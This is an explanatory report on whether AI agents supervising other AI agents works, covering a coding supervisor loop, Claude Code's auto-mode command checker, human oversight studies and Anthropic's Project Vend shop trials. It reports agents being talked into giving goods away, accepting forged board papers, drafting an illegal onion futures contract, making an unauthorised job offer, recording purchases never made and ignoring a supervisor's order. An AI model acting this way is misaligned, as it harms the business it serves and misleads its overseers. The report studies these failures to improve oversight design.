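# AI agents that manage other AI agents: does supervision by a model work in practice?

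## What it means for one AI agent to manage another

In some AI systems, one language-model agent manages another. The manager sets the goal, approves or rejects the result, and sometimes orders the work redone, while the other agent does the work. Designers took this arrangement from human companies and often kept the job titles. ChatDev, a simulated software firm from 2024, has a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer and a tester, all of them language models.

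A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it call tools (a web search, an email account, a program that runs code), feeds the result of each call back to it and lets it choose the next step. At each step, the model can use only what fits in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and long jobs produce more text than fits. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the agent that ran its office shop a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would have been too long for the window.

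In this report, the operator is the agent that does the work (called a "worker" in many papers), and the supervisor is the agent that manages it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, uses "supervisor", "manager" and "planner" as names for the same central agent, which picks an operator for each part of a task, passes it the background it needs, combines the results, and detects failures so that it can retry. Only the last of these duties involves checking the operator's work, so an agent can coordinate operators without supervising them much.

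### One supervision cycle

Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, built a coding system in which two models work together to repair a reported fault in a public software project. The supervisor is an expensive model that can only read and write text. The operator is a cheap model that can open the project's files, edit them and run commands.

1. The supervisor reads the fault report and writes up to three exploration tasks, for instance to find a named function and describe what it does.
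2. Operators carry out these tasks in parallel and send back short written summaries, since whole files would not fit in the supervisor's context window. The supervisor can ask for more, for up to three rounds, and must then write a plan that names the cause, the files to change, the exact edits and what to leave alone.
3. The operator makes the repair. On this first attempt it may depart from the plan where the code differs from what the supervisor assumed.
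4. The supervisor reads the repair and returns one of two verdicts, approve or revise, with corrections if it wants a revision.
5. Approval ends the job. After a "revise" the operator tries again, this time under orders to follow the corrections exactly.

A revision loop is one pass through "revise" and back. Liu's software allows at most three attempts at the repair, then hands over what it has even if the supervisor doesn't approve, so the supervisor can delay a bad repair but not stop it. The supervisor also never sees the project itself, so if an operator's summary leaves out an important line, the plan will probably leave it out too.

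### Directing, reviewing and the power to stop an action

An agent directs another when it splits up the task, plans it and gives instructions, and reviews when it accepts a piece of work or sends it back. It can do either without the other. For example, Liu also ran a stripped-down version, about 50 lines of code, in which the supervisor only reviewed and the operator worked as it liked.

A wrong instruction from a managing agent affects everything the managed agent does next, whereas a reviewing agent that misses a fault leaves the work as it was. An engineer at Anthropic described a system of agents that builds whole web applications. The engineer kept the planning agent away from technical detail, expecting an error in the plan to affect all the code that followed.

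In some systems, software enforces a supervisor's refusals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model judges risky commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a blocked command does not execute. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer route. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls in a person. *Mozi* (2026) describes a drug-discovery system with a blunter control, in which the software removes tools from an agent's list according to its role, so that an agent assigned to research cannot reach the costly computing clusters whatever its instructions.

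In other cases, the manager's authority exists only as text. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the office-shop experiment, an AI chief executive wrote to the AI shopkeeper that "All financial decisions require CEO approval", but Anthropic doesn't mention any software that enforced this rule. The shopkeeper could overlook the rule, but it could not buy anything without going through a human, because it had no access to a payment interface.

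Many designs fall between these. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) compares teams whose manager may only comment with teams whose manager can issue a directive that names what an operator must fix. The software puts the directive into the operator's context and can send the work back up to twice. This guarantees another attempt, but fixing the fault still depends on a language model following the directive.

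### Why put a model in charge

Anthropic gave its AI shopkeeper an AI chief executive partly to apply pressure. The executive could set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeper had to report back. In a human firm, a target works largely by making people try harder. Its effect on a language model is less clear. At the least, it keeps the goal in the context window alongside customers' pleas, though a line in the operator's instructions might do the same more cheaply.

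A better-supported reason is that operators are poor judges of their own output. The Anthropic engineer found that agents asked to grade their own work praised it confidently, even when a person could see it was mediocre. A separate judge was also lenient, but the engineer found it far easier to make that judge sceptical than to make the agent critical of itself. This took several rounds of reading the judge's logs and rewriting its instructions. In early runs, the judge would identify a real fault, dismiss it as minor, and approve the work. A separate judge is also less independent if it runs on the same model as the operator, because the two may make the same mistakes.

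Designers also want to separate planning from execution. Liu argues that an agent doing both gets "tunnel vision", and that a supervisor can think about the approach and its risks while the operator gets the code to run. The engineer's system used this separation to give the judging agent a firmer basis for its verdict than its impression of the result. Before each block of work, the building agent and the judging agent agreed in writing what would count as finished (one block had 27 criteria). The judge then clicked through the running application and failed the block if any score fell below a fixed threshold.

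Expensive models reason better, but most of the text in a long job is routine, so a designer can save money by using an expensive model for the difficult judgements and cheap models for the rest. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) gives figures for a loose version of this, in which a cheap model does the whole job and consults an expensive one when it gets stuck. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, the cheap Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 to consult. With an advisor, the mid-priced Sonnet 4.6 gained 2.7 percentage points on a coding test at 11.9% less cost per task, but the comparison is less clear because extended reasoning was on for the solo run and off for the advised one. Anthropic sells these models and reported the figures itself. The advisor also had no veto, and the cheaper model decided when to consult it, so the results support paying for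 an expensive model's direction but give little evidence about its use as a reviewer.

### The limits of human attention

The remaining reason to use a model as a supervisor is that people get tired and bored. Claude Code used to ask the user to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Most commands are harmless, so the 97% alone is little evidence that users are inattentive. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while the model check behind auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

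Some of this large gap is likely to be real. But the testers worked in a test environment where they had no project of their own to lose, and the published comparison counts dangerous commands stopped but not harmless ones blocked by mistake. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested whether better tools would help people supervise an agent. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser and leaves a record of its steps. In a first study, twelve people used the standard record, and they and the agent together often made mistakes. Ten of the twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended in a wrong answer.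 The researchers then tried three alternative summaries of the record on another twelve people and built a new interface around the one that did best. The interface listed the requirements of the task, marked each as met, unknown or contradicted, set out the agent's assumptions, and linked every item to the relevant screenshot.

For the final test, twelve new participants, all employees of a large technology firm, judged finished answers with the old interface and with the new one, which was designed to help people find errors. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly spotted an error, they took about 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% to 77.1%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. Confidence also rose, most of all among people who had accepted a wrong answer, where it went from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point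 scale. With only twelve participants, none of these results is precise, and the plausible range for the gain in speed includes zero.

The likely cause also matters for model supervisors. The researchers marked up the new interface by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so where the agent wrongly concluded that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A supervisor that relies on an agent's account of itself can be misled in the same way, whether the supervisor is a person or a model. Anthropic's auto mode avoids this by showing the judging model the user's messages and the agent's commands but removing the agent's explanations, so that they cannot sway the verdict.

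Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept that people oversee agents badly, but would redesign the work around the person, with deliberate pauses, rotation of reviewers and practice to maintain their skills. They argue that agents produce material faster than anyone can review it, and that long use of automation weakens the skills a reviewer needs. If they are right about the loss of skill, the person behind a model supervisor will get less practice and become worse at noticing what the model misses, and a trial of the model will not show this.

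### What counts as working

A supervised operator might produce good work because the operator is good, so testing the supervisor requires comparing the results with those of the same operator doing the same tasks alone. The Anthropic engineer ran roughly this comparison, asking a single agent and the full system to build a program for making video games. The single agent's game did not respond to the controls. The full system's game was playable, but the run cost more than twenty times as much. The comparison covered only one request, and the full system added a planner, a judge and a lot of computing time together, so the result does not show how much the judge contributed.

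Some simple accounting shows how a supervisor can do harm even when it catches real errors. Let e be the share of tasks that the operator gets wrong by itself. The supervisor reviews everything and flags a share c of the faulty work, its catch rate. The operator then fixes a share r of what the supervisor caught. The supervisor also flags a share f of the sound work, the false-rejection rate, and revision spoils a share d of that. Then:

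final error = e(1 − c r) + (1 − e) f d

The left-hand term covers the operator's errors that remain because the supervisor missed them or the operator failed to fix them. The right-hand term covers new errors in work that was correct before the supervisor sent it back.

In an illustrative example, with numbers not drawn from any experiment, an operator gets 20% of its tasks wrong (e = 0.20), fixes 80% of the errors reported to it (r = 0.8) and spoils 25% of the sound work it has to redo (d = 0.25). Its supervisor rejects 20% of sound work (f = 0.2). Redoing sound work adds errors to 4% of all tasks (0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25), however many real errors the supervisor catches. If the supervisor catches 50% of the operator's errors, 12% of tasks keep their original errors and the total error rate is 16%, compared with 20% for the operator alone. If it catches only 20%, 16.8% of tasks keep their original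 errors and the total rises to 20.8%. The supervisor breaks even when it catches 25% of the errors.

The break-even point moves quickly with the quality of the operator. In general it is

c = (1 − e) f d / (e r)

and with the other numbers unchanged, an operator that errs on 10% of tasks needs a supervisor that catches 56% of its errors. Below an error rate of about 6% even a perfect catch rate would not pay, because there is too little left to fix and too much sound work to spoil. The Anthropic engineer ran into something like this in practice. With an older model, Opus 4.5, the judge caught meaningful faults throughout the build. With Opus 4.6 many of the same tasks came within what the building agent did reliably alone, and on those the judge became overhead, though it still helped with the harder parts.

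*Correction and Corruption* (2026) measures the same balance with two rates, the share of wrong answers that a second step corrects and the share of right answers that it corrupts, which correspond to c r and f d. One test gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution from a Mistral model and had it solve each problem again. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but lost 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, the Mistral model corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Neither model supervised the other, but the same arithmetic applies to supervision. The weaker model's help lowered Llama's accuracy partly because Llama had many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

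False rejections are easy to underrate because a strict reviewer looks careful. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) classifies models' reasons for rejecting correct code. These include requirements that nobody stated, extreme cases not mentioned in the task, and predicted crashes without evidence in the code. An operator that follows such a review has to change working code.

How much correct work a reviser breaks depends partly on the information it has. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (2026), models corrected their own transcripts of recorded speech. When they had only the text, they introduced errors into 13% to 32% of the correct transcripts, once changing "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing". When they could also hear the recording, they did so in 1% to 3%. The corresponding rate in the example above, f times d, is 5%. If it were 13%, even the supervisor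 that catches half of all errors would leave the total above 22%.

More rounds of review do not necessarily make up for a bad supervisor. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same kind of equation repeatedly to a model that revises its own answers. If all the work in the example were reviewed and revised in every round and the rates never changed, the error would settle at about 11% with the better supervisor and about 24% with the worse one, whatever its starting level. In a real revision loop, however, approved work leaves after the first review, along with any errors the supervisor missed, and later rounds cover only the work the supervisor rejected.

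The formula also covers only what happens after the operator has finished. By then, a supervisor that directs the operator has already changed its error rate, e, since a good plan lowers it and a bad one raises it. The comparison therefore has to be with the operator's error rate when it works alone.

A supervisor that only blocks actions can more easily do more good than harm. Blocking a dangerous command also fixes the problem, so r is close to 1, and mistakenly blocking a harmless one usually leads to just one retry, so d is small. In Anthropic's tests, the full auto-mode check missed 17% of real commands that went beyond what the user had authorised, though there were only 52 of them, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Its fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions. Anthropic added a slower second stage to reduce false blocks and accepted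 more misses in exchange.

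## An AI chief executive over an AI shopkeeper at Anthropic

Project Vend, Anthropic's office shop, is probably the best-known case of one language model managing another in a real business. An AI shopkeeper first ran the shop alone and lost money. Anthropic then gave it an AI chief executive, and the shop eventually made a small profit. Anthropic changed so much else between the two phases that they make a poor comparison of an operator with and without a supervisor. The record of what the chief executive approved, refused and missed is more informative.

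### The shopkeeper alone

The first phase lasted about a month in the spring of 2025, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's partner was Andon Labs, an AI safety company that had already built a simulated vending business for agents to run. The real shop was a small fridge in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom, with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. An agent nicknamed Claudius, running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, operated it. Claudius was told that it owned the shop, should generate profits and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack, nearly all of them Anthropic employees. Staff at Andon Labs acted as its wholesaler and restocked the fridge.

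Claudius was good at finding products, and quickly located two suppliers when someone asked for a Dutch chocolate milk, but it struggled to make money from them. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. When employees began ordering tungsten cubes, Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. According to Lewis-Kraus in *What Is Claude?*, one day's tungsten sales in April reduced the business's net worth by 17%.

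Customers also talked Claudius into discounts. In Anthropic's video about the project, transcribed in Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, an employee describes persuading Claudius that he was the company's "preeminent legal influencer". Claudius gave him a discount code for his followers and later a free tungsten cube. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* reports that another employee got $200 from Claudius by claiming that it had already promised a discount.

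An employee asked Claudius why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed this was an excellent point and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days. A manager might correct this kind of lapse, since Claudius had reached the right policy but failed to keep to it.

In *Autonomous Organizations*, a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Andon Labs co-founder Axel Backlund said that Claudius usually resisted tricks that took only a message or two, but always gave in when someone built up a story over ten or more messages. A manager that had not read the conversation might also have been harder to persuade, since it would in principle judge the request afresh.

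Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. It proposed stronger instructions, better business tools and some structured reflection on results. In the same report, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models might go wrong for similar reasons. That warning later proved relevant to its choice of chief executive.

### The second phase

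Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later to Sonnet 4.5. It gave Claudius a database of customers and orders, an inventory that always showed what each item had cost, and a web browser for comparing suppliers. Claudius could now send payment links to collect money before it ordered anything. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and to the New York and London offices.

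Ten customers might write to the shopkeeper at once in separate Slack threads, and a single agent that jumped between them served them all badly. Backlund explained in Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 interview, that Andon Labs split the shopkeeper, Claudius, into parallel branches that shared some memory, so that each could concentrate on one conversation.

The supervisor was a second agent, Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius. Petersson said that Claudius had not been prioritizing the finances, so Andon Labs wrote instructions for Cash that pushed it very hard towards profit. Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", which are goals with measurable targets, and one of its targets was to make no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report to Cash in a Slack channel reserved for the two agents. Cash also ruled on requests to treat a customer leniently.

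Cash, the agent that Andon Labs had added to watch the money, made a subtraction error in a message to Claudius about financial discipline. The message congratulated Claudius on a day's revenue of $408.75, about twice the target. The shop had taken $2,649.20 towards its quarterly revenue target of $15,000, and Cash gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25 instead of $12,350.80. Nothing suggests that the error did any harm.

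Anthropic also added a third agent, Clothius, to design and order T-shirts, hats and other branded goods. Clothius had its own design tools. It took over a popular and fiddly part of the business, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash denied more than 100 of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers. But Anthropic reports that it approved about eight times as many, which works out to an approval rate of roughly 89%. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled.

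The fall in discounts therefore overstates what the shop saved, because a full refund gives up more money than a discount. On a hypothetical $15 item, a 20% discount costs the shop $3. A full refund costs it $15 if the customer keeps the item, so one extra refund cancels the saving from five avoided discounts.

Anthropic published the proportional changes but not the starting numbers or the sums of money, so the shop could have gained or lost money overall. The result depends on how common refunds were before. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts and 5 refunds a month on such items. Cutting discounts to 20 would save $240 and tripling refunds to 15 would cost $150, so the shop would gain $90. If it had been giving 10 refunds a month, tripling them would cost $300 and the shop would lose $60. Doubling the store credits would make either result worse.

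Some of those refunds may have been proper. A shop owes a refund when an order never arrives, and a shop with more sites and sales will have more failed orders. Anthropic doesn't say whether it adjusted the figures for the growth in sales. If it didn't, the rise in refunds looks less bad and the fall in discounts more impressive.

Cash approved 89% of the requests to be lenient. A rate that high could mean that Claudius made sensible requests, but Claudius had a record of giving money away. If half of the requests deserved a refusal and all of Cash's denials were correct, Cash caught only about 22% of the bad ones. Nobody has published an independent judgement of the requests, so the true catch rate is unknown.

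Cash may also have helped in a way that the count of denials leaves out, since Claudius may have offered fewer discounts if it had to ask first. An 80% fall in discounts would be hard to explain by about 100 refusals alone, unless discounts had been rare. But Anthropic also rewrote Claudius's instructions to discourage unwise discounts, and it reports that customers had begun to tire of asking for discounts.

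Backlund described in Latent Space how the approvals came about. Cash was strict at first and kept track of the margins. Claudius would reply that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and should get a discount, and Cash would agree to make an exception. After more back and forth, the two agents would settle on the same view. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that ran the project, told CBS News that the pair "negotiate" and eventually agree on a price.

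This arrangement lost much of the benefit of a second judge. Cash had not seen the customer's ten messages, but it received the customer's case from Claudius, which had already accepted it and now argued for it. Cash was also in its own long conversation with Claudius, which kept pleading, and Claudius itself had been weakest in long conversations. A supervisor that saw only the order, the cost and the customer's history might have refused more often, though neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs reports trying one.

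### The onion contract

Discounts are small matters of judgement, and a manager can be too generous without being plainly wrong. The agents made a clearer error when a product engineer asked Claudius whether it would agree to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Neither agent saw a problem, and Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and drafted the terms itself.

It had found suppliers quoting $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, took the middle of the range, and proposed to lock in 400 pounds at $0.65, for a total of $260. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January. If they cost more than $0.65 a pound, the shop would pay the engineer the difference, and if they cost less, the engineer would pay the shop the difference. Cash added that the same arrangement could work for other bulk goods. Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans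 contracts of this kind. Cash cancelled the plan and apologised for "the initial overreach".

Few human shop managers would have known the law either, so it shouldn't count heavily against Cash. But the terms would have been bad for the shop even if they were legal. Under Cash's draft, the shop would never handle any onions and would only be betting on their price. At $1.00 a pound it would owe the engineer $140, and at $0.50 it would receive $60. It could win at most $260, if onions became free, but its possible loss had no limit, and it charged no fee for taking this risk. Cash had separately ordered Claudius not to price anything below a 50% margin, but its own draft included no margin.

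The supervisor missed the error in a customer's doubtful suggestion, worked out the details and proposed extending it. Only a colleague who happened to know an obscure law caught the problem.

A person also had to step in when an employee reported that people were taking items from the fridge without paying. Claudius first proposed messaging the thieves, although it could not identify them. It then offered the employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When another employee objected that it had no authority to hire anyone, Claudius replied that this "would need CEO approval anyway". The approval rule had not stopped it from making the offer and starting to negotiate the wage without approval. It is unclear whether Cash would have refused.

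### Overnight conversations and a disputed election

Anthropic and Andon Labs staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the two agents had been writing to each other all night. Their messages had drifted from sales to what they called "eternal transcendence". In one exchange Cash announced an "ultimate final achievement" of $527 in revenue and an "infinite pipeline" over 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius called this recognition from its chief executive perfect and listed the night's achievements again in capital letters.

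Anthropic compares the pattern to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" described in its safety documentation for the Claude 4 models, where two copies of Claude left to talk at length drifted towards spiritual themes. Petersson tentatively suggested in Latent Space that as the agents keep talking, their own messages fill the context and crowd out outside information, and both drift back towards the helpful assistant behaviour they learned in training. When Andon Labs grouped the shop's messages by similarity of meaning, one group contained so much spiritual language that a model labelled it religious and existential.

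The drift matters because it happened in the channel Anthropic had created for Cash to supervise the shopkeeper and apply pressure. At night there were presumably few customers to discuss, so each agent had little to respond to except the other's praise, and it replied with more. A supervisor less inclined to return praise might have ended the conversation, and a limit on the number of messages would have. Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem by giving firmer instructions.

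Claudius ran the vote on what to call the AI chief executive, and Anthropic's employees treated it as a chance for mischief. One told Claudius that Tim Cook, the head of Apple, had reported that every Apple employee supported his suggestion, and Claudius added 164,000 votes. Another claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of Anthropic had voted for "Big Dawg", a name proposed by a colleague called Mihir, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius lost track of what the vote was about and announced that Mihir was now chief executive. Petersson recalls that Mihir resigned the next day.

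Accounts differ on what this did to Cash. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that Claudius stripped Cash of control. In Anthropic's version, the project's human overseers took control back from Mihir and gave it to Cash, which they had already chosen for the job. That suggests Cash had not yet started, in which case the episode is evidence about the operator, not about supervision by Cash. It still exposes a weakness in the arrangement, because Claudius judged who its boss was from text it read, and customers could send it text.

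### Whether the supervisor made the shop profitable

The shop did improve. The Decoder reads Anthropic's chart of weekly results as showing heavy losses in April and May 2025 and steady weekly profits from October. In its video, Anthropic describes the total for the second part of the experiment as "a modest amount of money".

Cash could have contributed to the improvement, but so could almost every other change. The newer models were better at reasoning about business in general. An inventory that shows what each item cost makes it harder to sell at a loss by accident, and payment links protect against customers who order something and never pay. Either change would have helped without a chief executive. Anthropic also acknowledges that the phases were not clearly separated, because it kept changing the system throughout.

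The timing is weak evidence that Cash brought about the shop's steady profits, which began in October. Cash's message about the quarterly target refers to the third quarter, so if it meant the calendar quarter, Cash was working by the end of September at the latest. Cash may have needed a few weeks to adjust, but later improvements to the model or its instructions would also fit those dates.

Anthropic's staff also reviewed purchase requests and stepped in when Claudius got stuck. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that Andon Labs let most purchases through but would stop something like a $6,000 titanium cube. These checks limited the worst losses, so the shop's results would understate the damage either agent could do without them.

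Anthropic could have tested Cash's effect more fairly by running the same shopkeeper, with the same tools and instructions, with and without Cash over the same period. It could have switched Cash on and off in alternate weeks, or used it at only some sites. The results would still have been noisy, since a few bulk orders or one determined prankster could greatly change a week's profit in a shop this small. Anthropic describes Project Vend as a free-form experiment and did not design it to measure the effect of a manager.

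Anthropic concluded that Cash, the chief executive, "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance", and that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash. A company that sells AI models has little reason to play down a success by one of them, so this conclusion deserves some weight. But it is a judgement by people who watched the shop and had no comparison.

### Anthropic's explanation

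Anthropic gives two reasons for the failure. The first is that Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, so the chief executive shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots. An employee in the video says that having Claude as both chief executive and store manager was "just too similar". The second reason is that training to be helpful had left both agents making decisions like a friend who wants to be nice.

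A supervisor built on another company's model should do better if the trouble was the shared model, but it might be just as lenient if the trouble was helpfulness, because developers train most of these models to please the people they talk to. Petersson leans towards helpfulness, because he thinks the agents were still helpful assistants underneath, however hard Andon Labs instructed them to behave otherwise. Project Vend can't show which explanation is right, since Anthropic reports no trial with a different model in Cash's place. Controlled tests of how often models make the same mistakes are better evidence.

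The onion contract fits both explanations. The two agents may have overlooked the law because they had the same gaps in their knowledge, or welcomed the customer's idea because both were eager to please. The leniency with refunds points more towards helpfulness, since Cash kept finding reasons to make exceptions despite instructions to protect profit.

Anthropic credits more of the improvement to procedure. In the first phase, Claudius answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices rose and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. Anthropic describes the change as rediscovering that bureaucracy matters, and ranks it among its most effective.

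There was no control group for this claim either, but the mechanism is easier to follow. A price lookup gave Claudius new information about what the supplier charges, while Cash mostly added another opinion from the same model. The lookup is close to an external check, a test that doesn't rely on a model's judgement, though Claudius still had to interpret what it found.

Anthropic also thinks that Clothius was a more successful addition than Cash, partly because its role was clearly separate from Claudius's. Its stress balls, printed with Anthropic's name, were its most popular custom product, and The Decoder puts their profit margin at over 40%. Some tungsten cubes finally made money too. But Clothius had advantages unrelated to how the agents divided the work. Employees were already keen on branded goods, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine that made engraving the cubes cheaper.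 Clothius also sold hats with the shop's name on them at a loss of about 50%, and Anthropic isn't sure why. Cash's rule about margins evidently did not prevent this, if it applied to Clothius and was in force at the time, but a checkout system that rejected any price below cost would have.

Anthropic next handed the shop to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, who were new to tricking it. In Anthropic's own offices, the relationship between the agents changed as the models improved. By the time of the 2026 interview with Latent Space, both ran on a newer Sonnet model. Cash developed new projects, such as a mystery box to sell, and Claudius handled the daily requests. Backlund said that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low, so it had less need of a strict manager. This fits the break-even calculation, in which a supervisor has less to contribute as the operator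 improves. Cash had become more of a colleague with its own job, the arrangement that had worked for Clothius.

Cash still tried to give orders. By then the agents could buy goods from sites such as Amazon, and in one exchange Cash told Claudius not to buy an item because Cash would buy it. Claudius had already started the checkout and did not read the message until the order had gone through. It then reported the purchase directly below Cash's instruction. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had failed to follow its orders, and that they would have to talk about Claudius's job.

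## Later trials in a newsroom and in Andon Labs' shops

For three weeks in late 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* hosted one of Anthropic's AI-run shops in its newsroom. The shopkeeper, Claudius, worked alone at first and then under a chief executive, Seymour Cash. In 2026 Andon Labs opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both with AI managers. None of these was a controlled trial, but they show what an AI manager caught and what it got wrong when real customers and staff were involved.

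### Claudius alone in the newsroom

Joanna Stern, who looked after the machine, describes the trial in an article that To Vima republished. The shop was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen but no sensors or locks, so Claudius depended on Stern to log what was on the shelves. Wilkins reports in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt* that Claudius started with $1,000. People approved its orders at first, and later it could place orders of up to $80 by itself.

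This Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase of Project Vend, and it failed in much the same way. It kept to its rules while only a few people could write to it on Slack. Once nearly 70 journalists had access, they twice talked it into giving its stock away, the first time over more than 140 messages. It also bought a PlayStation 5, a live fish and some wine, which went to the staff for free. A PlayStation costs several times the $80 limit, so either a person let the order through or the limit didn't work as Wilkins describes.

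Reports of the losses differ. Stern writes that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of its time alone, and that the newspaper returned the PlayStation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* gives losses of more than $1,000 for the whole trial, and Wilkins reports a final debt of about $1,000. An older headline linked from Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) puts the losses at only "hundreds of dollars". A refund of roughly $500 for the PlayStation probably explains the difference, since it would reduce a loss of just over $1,000 to several hundred. It is also unclear whether the debt is in addition to the $1,000 that Claudius started with. If it is, the shop lost about twice as much.

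Stern's figure dates from before Cash arrived. Nobody seems to have published what the shop lost under Cash, so readers can't judge from the shop's losses whether the supervisor helped.

### Why Seymour Cash gave way

After a week, Anthropic moved Claudius to Sonnet 4.5 and put Cash in charge. Cash reported in the agents' private channel that it had stopped the free promotion, and for a while Claudius refused price cuts and special orders. The new model may account for some of the improvement, since Anthropic made both changes at once.

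Then a reporter gave Claudius forged papers in which a company board suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius told Cash about them. The Decoder writes that both agents accepted the news without question, but Stern, who could read their channel, writes that Cash went into a "tailspin" and discussed it with Claudius before giving in. Everything in the shop became free again.

Cash had dealt with the free promotion but not with the forgery, probably because of the information it had in each case. It knew that the price was zero and that it had been ordered to make a profit, so it could detect the conflict. To reject the papers, it needed to know who sat on the board and what they had decided. Stern mentions no company register that either agent could consult and no person whom Cash asked. Cash had only what Claudius told it, and Claudius had only what the reporter had supplied,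 so discussing the papers with Claudius gave Cash no new evidence about whether they were genuine.

A shrewder supervisor might still have been suspicious, because the documents suited the customers so well. But if real and forged instructions arrive by the same route, even a suspicious agent that can't check them has to obey some forgeries or ignore some real instructions from its owners. A fixed rule would have worked better, such as one that let only messages in a channel closed to customers change Cash's powers. Andon Labs could have enforced such a rule in software without making either agent smarter.

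Anthropic and Andon Labs gave another explanation: Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window had filled up with conversations and instructions. This might explain why Claudius weakened over time, but it explains less about Cash, since a shorter history would not have helped Cash identify the directors. Logan Graham of Anthropic also told Stern that the model had fewer guardrails than the version Anthropic's customers use.

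Andon Labs' agent Vendo faced a similar trick in 2026, when about 25 *Fortune* journalists tested it by asking it to buy supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that an editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead and Vendo rejected it. He mentions no chief executive above Vendo. The rejection is weak evidence that operators have solved the problem of forged documents, because the letter seems to have supported a request for goods that Vendo would have refused anyway.

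Vendo's other mistakes would have been hard for a supervisor to catch from its notes. It lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made, then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. A manager who read the notes would have believed the work was on schedule, but a list of actual payments would have shown immediately that purchases were missing.

### A chief executive that echoed its operators

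Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (August 2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. In one deployment, a chief executive agent managed two operations agents. This arrangement matches Cash, Claudius and Clothius in Project Vend, though Andon Labs doesn't name the site. Over months of work, neither operations agent tried to overrule or sidestep the chief executive.

The operators' obedience helped little when the chief executive simply agreed with them. After one customer suggested selling gym membership cards, an operations agent announced that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk" and promised a proposal within two hours. It was still looking up the gym's prices, so the estimate can't have had much basis. The chief executive, which ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4, repeated both claims, praised the customer in capital letters,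 and told the agent to go ahead.

The Indie Feed's *When AI Agents Run Businesses*, a summary of an interview with Andon Labs' founders, describes Cash and Claudius as "often converging on similar decisions". The wording is the summary's, but it fits what Axel Backlund told Latent Space about Claudius persuading a strict Cash to change its mind. Convergence would have done no harm if Claudius had usually given way to Cash.

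The chief executive also created problems. Customers once asked for refunds that only Andon Labs' staff could issue, and the staff didn't respond for a while. Although the agent could only wait, it wrote repeated notes about a "nuclear" payment crisis and created a string of pointless tasks. Andon Labs found such escalation strongest when agents wrote to each other, and warned that in extreme cases the agents stopped using their tools efficiently.

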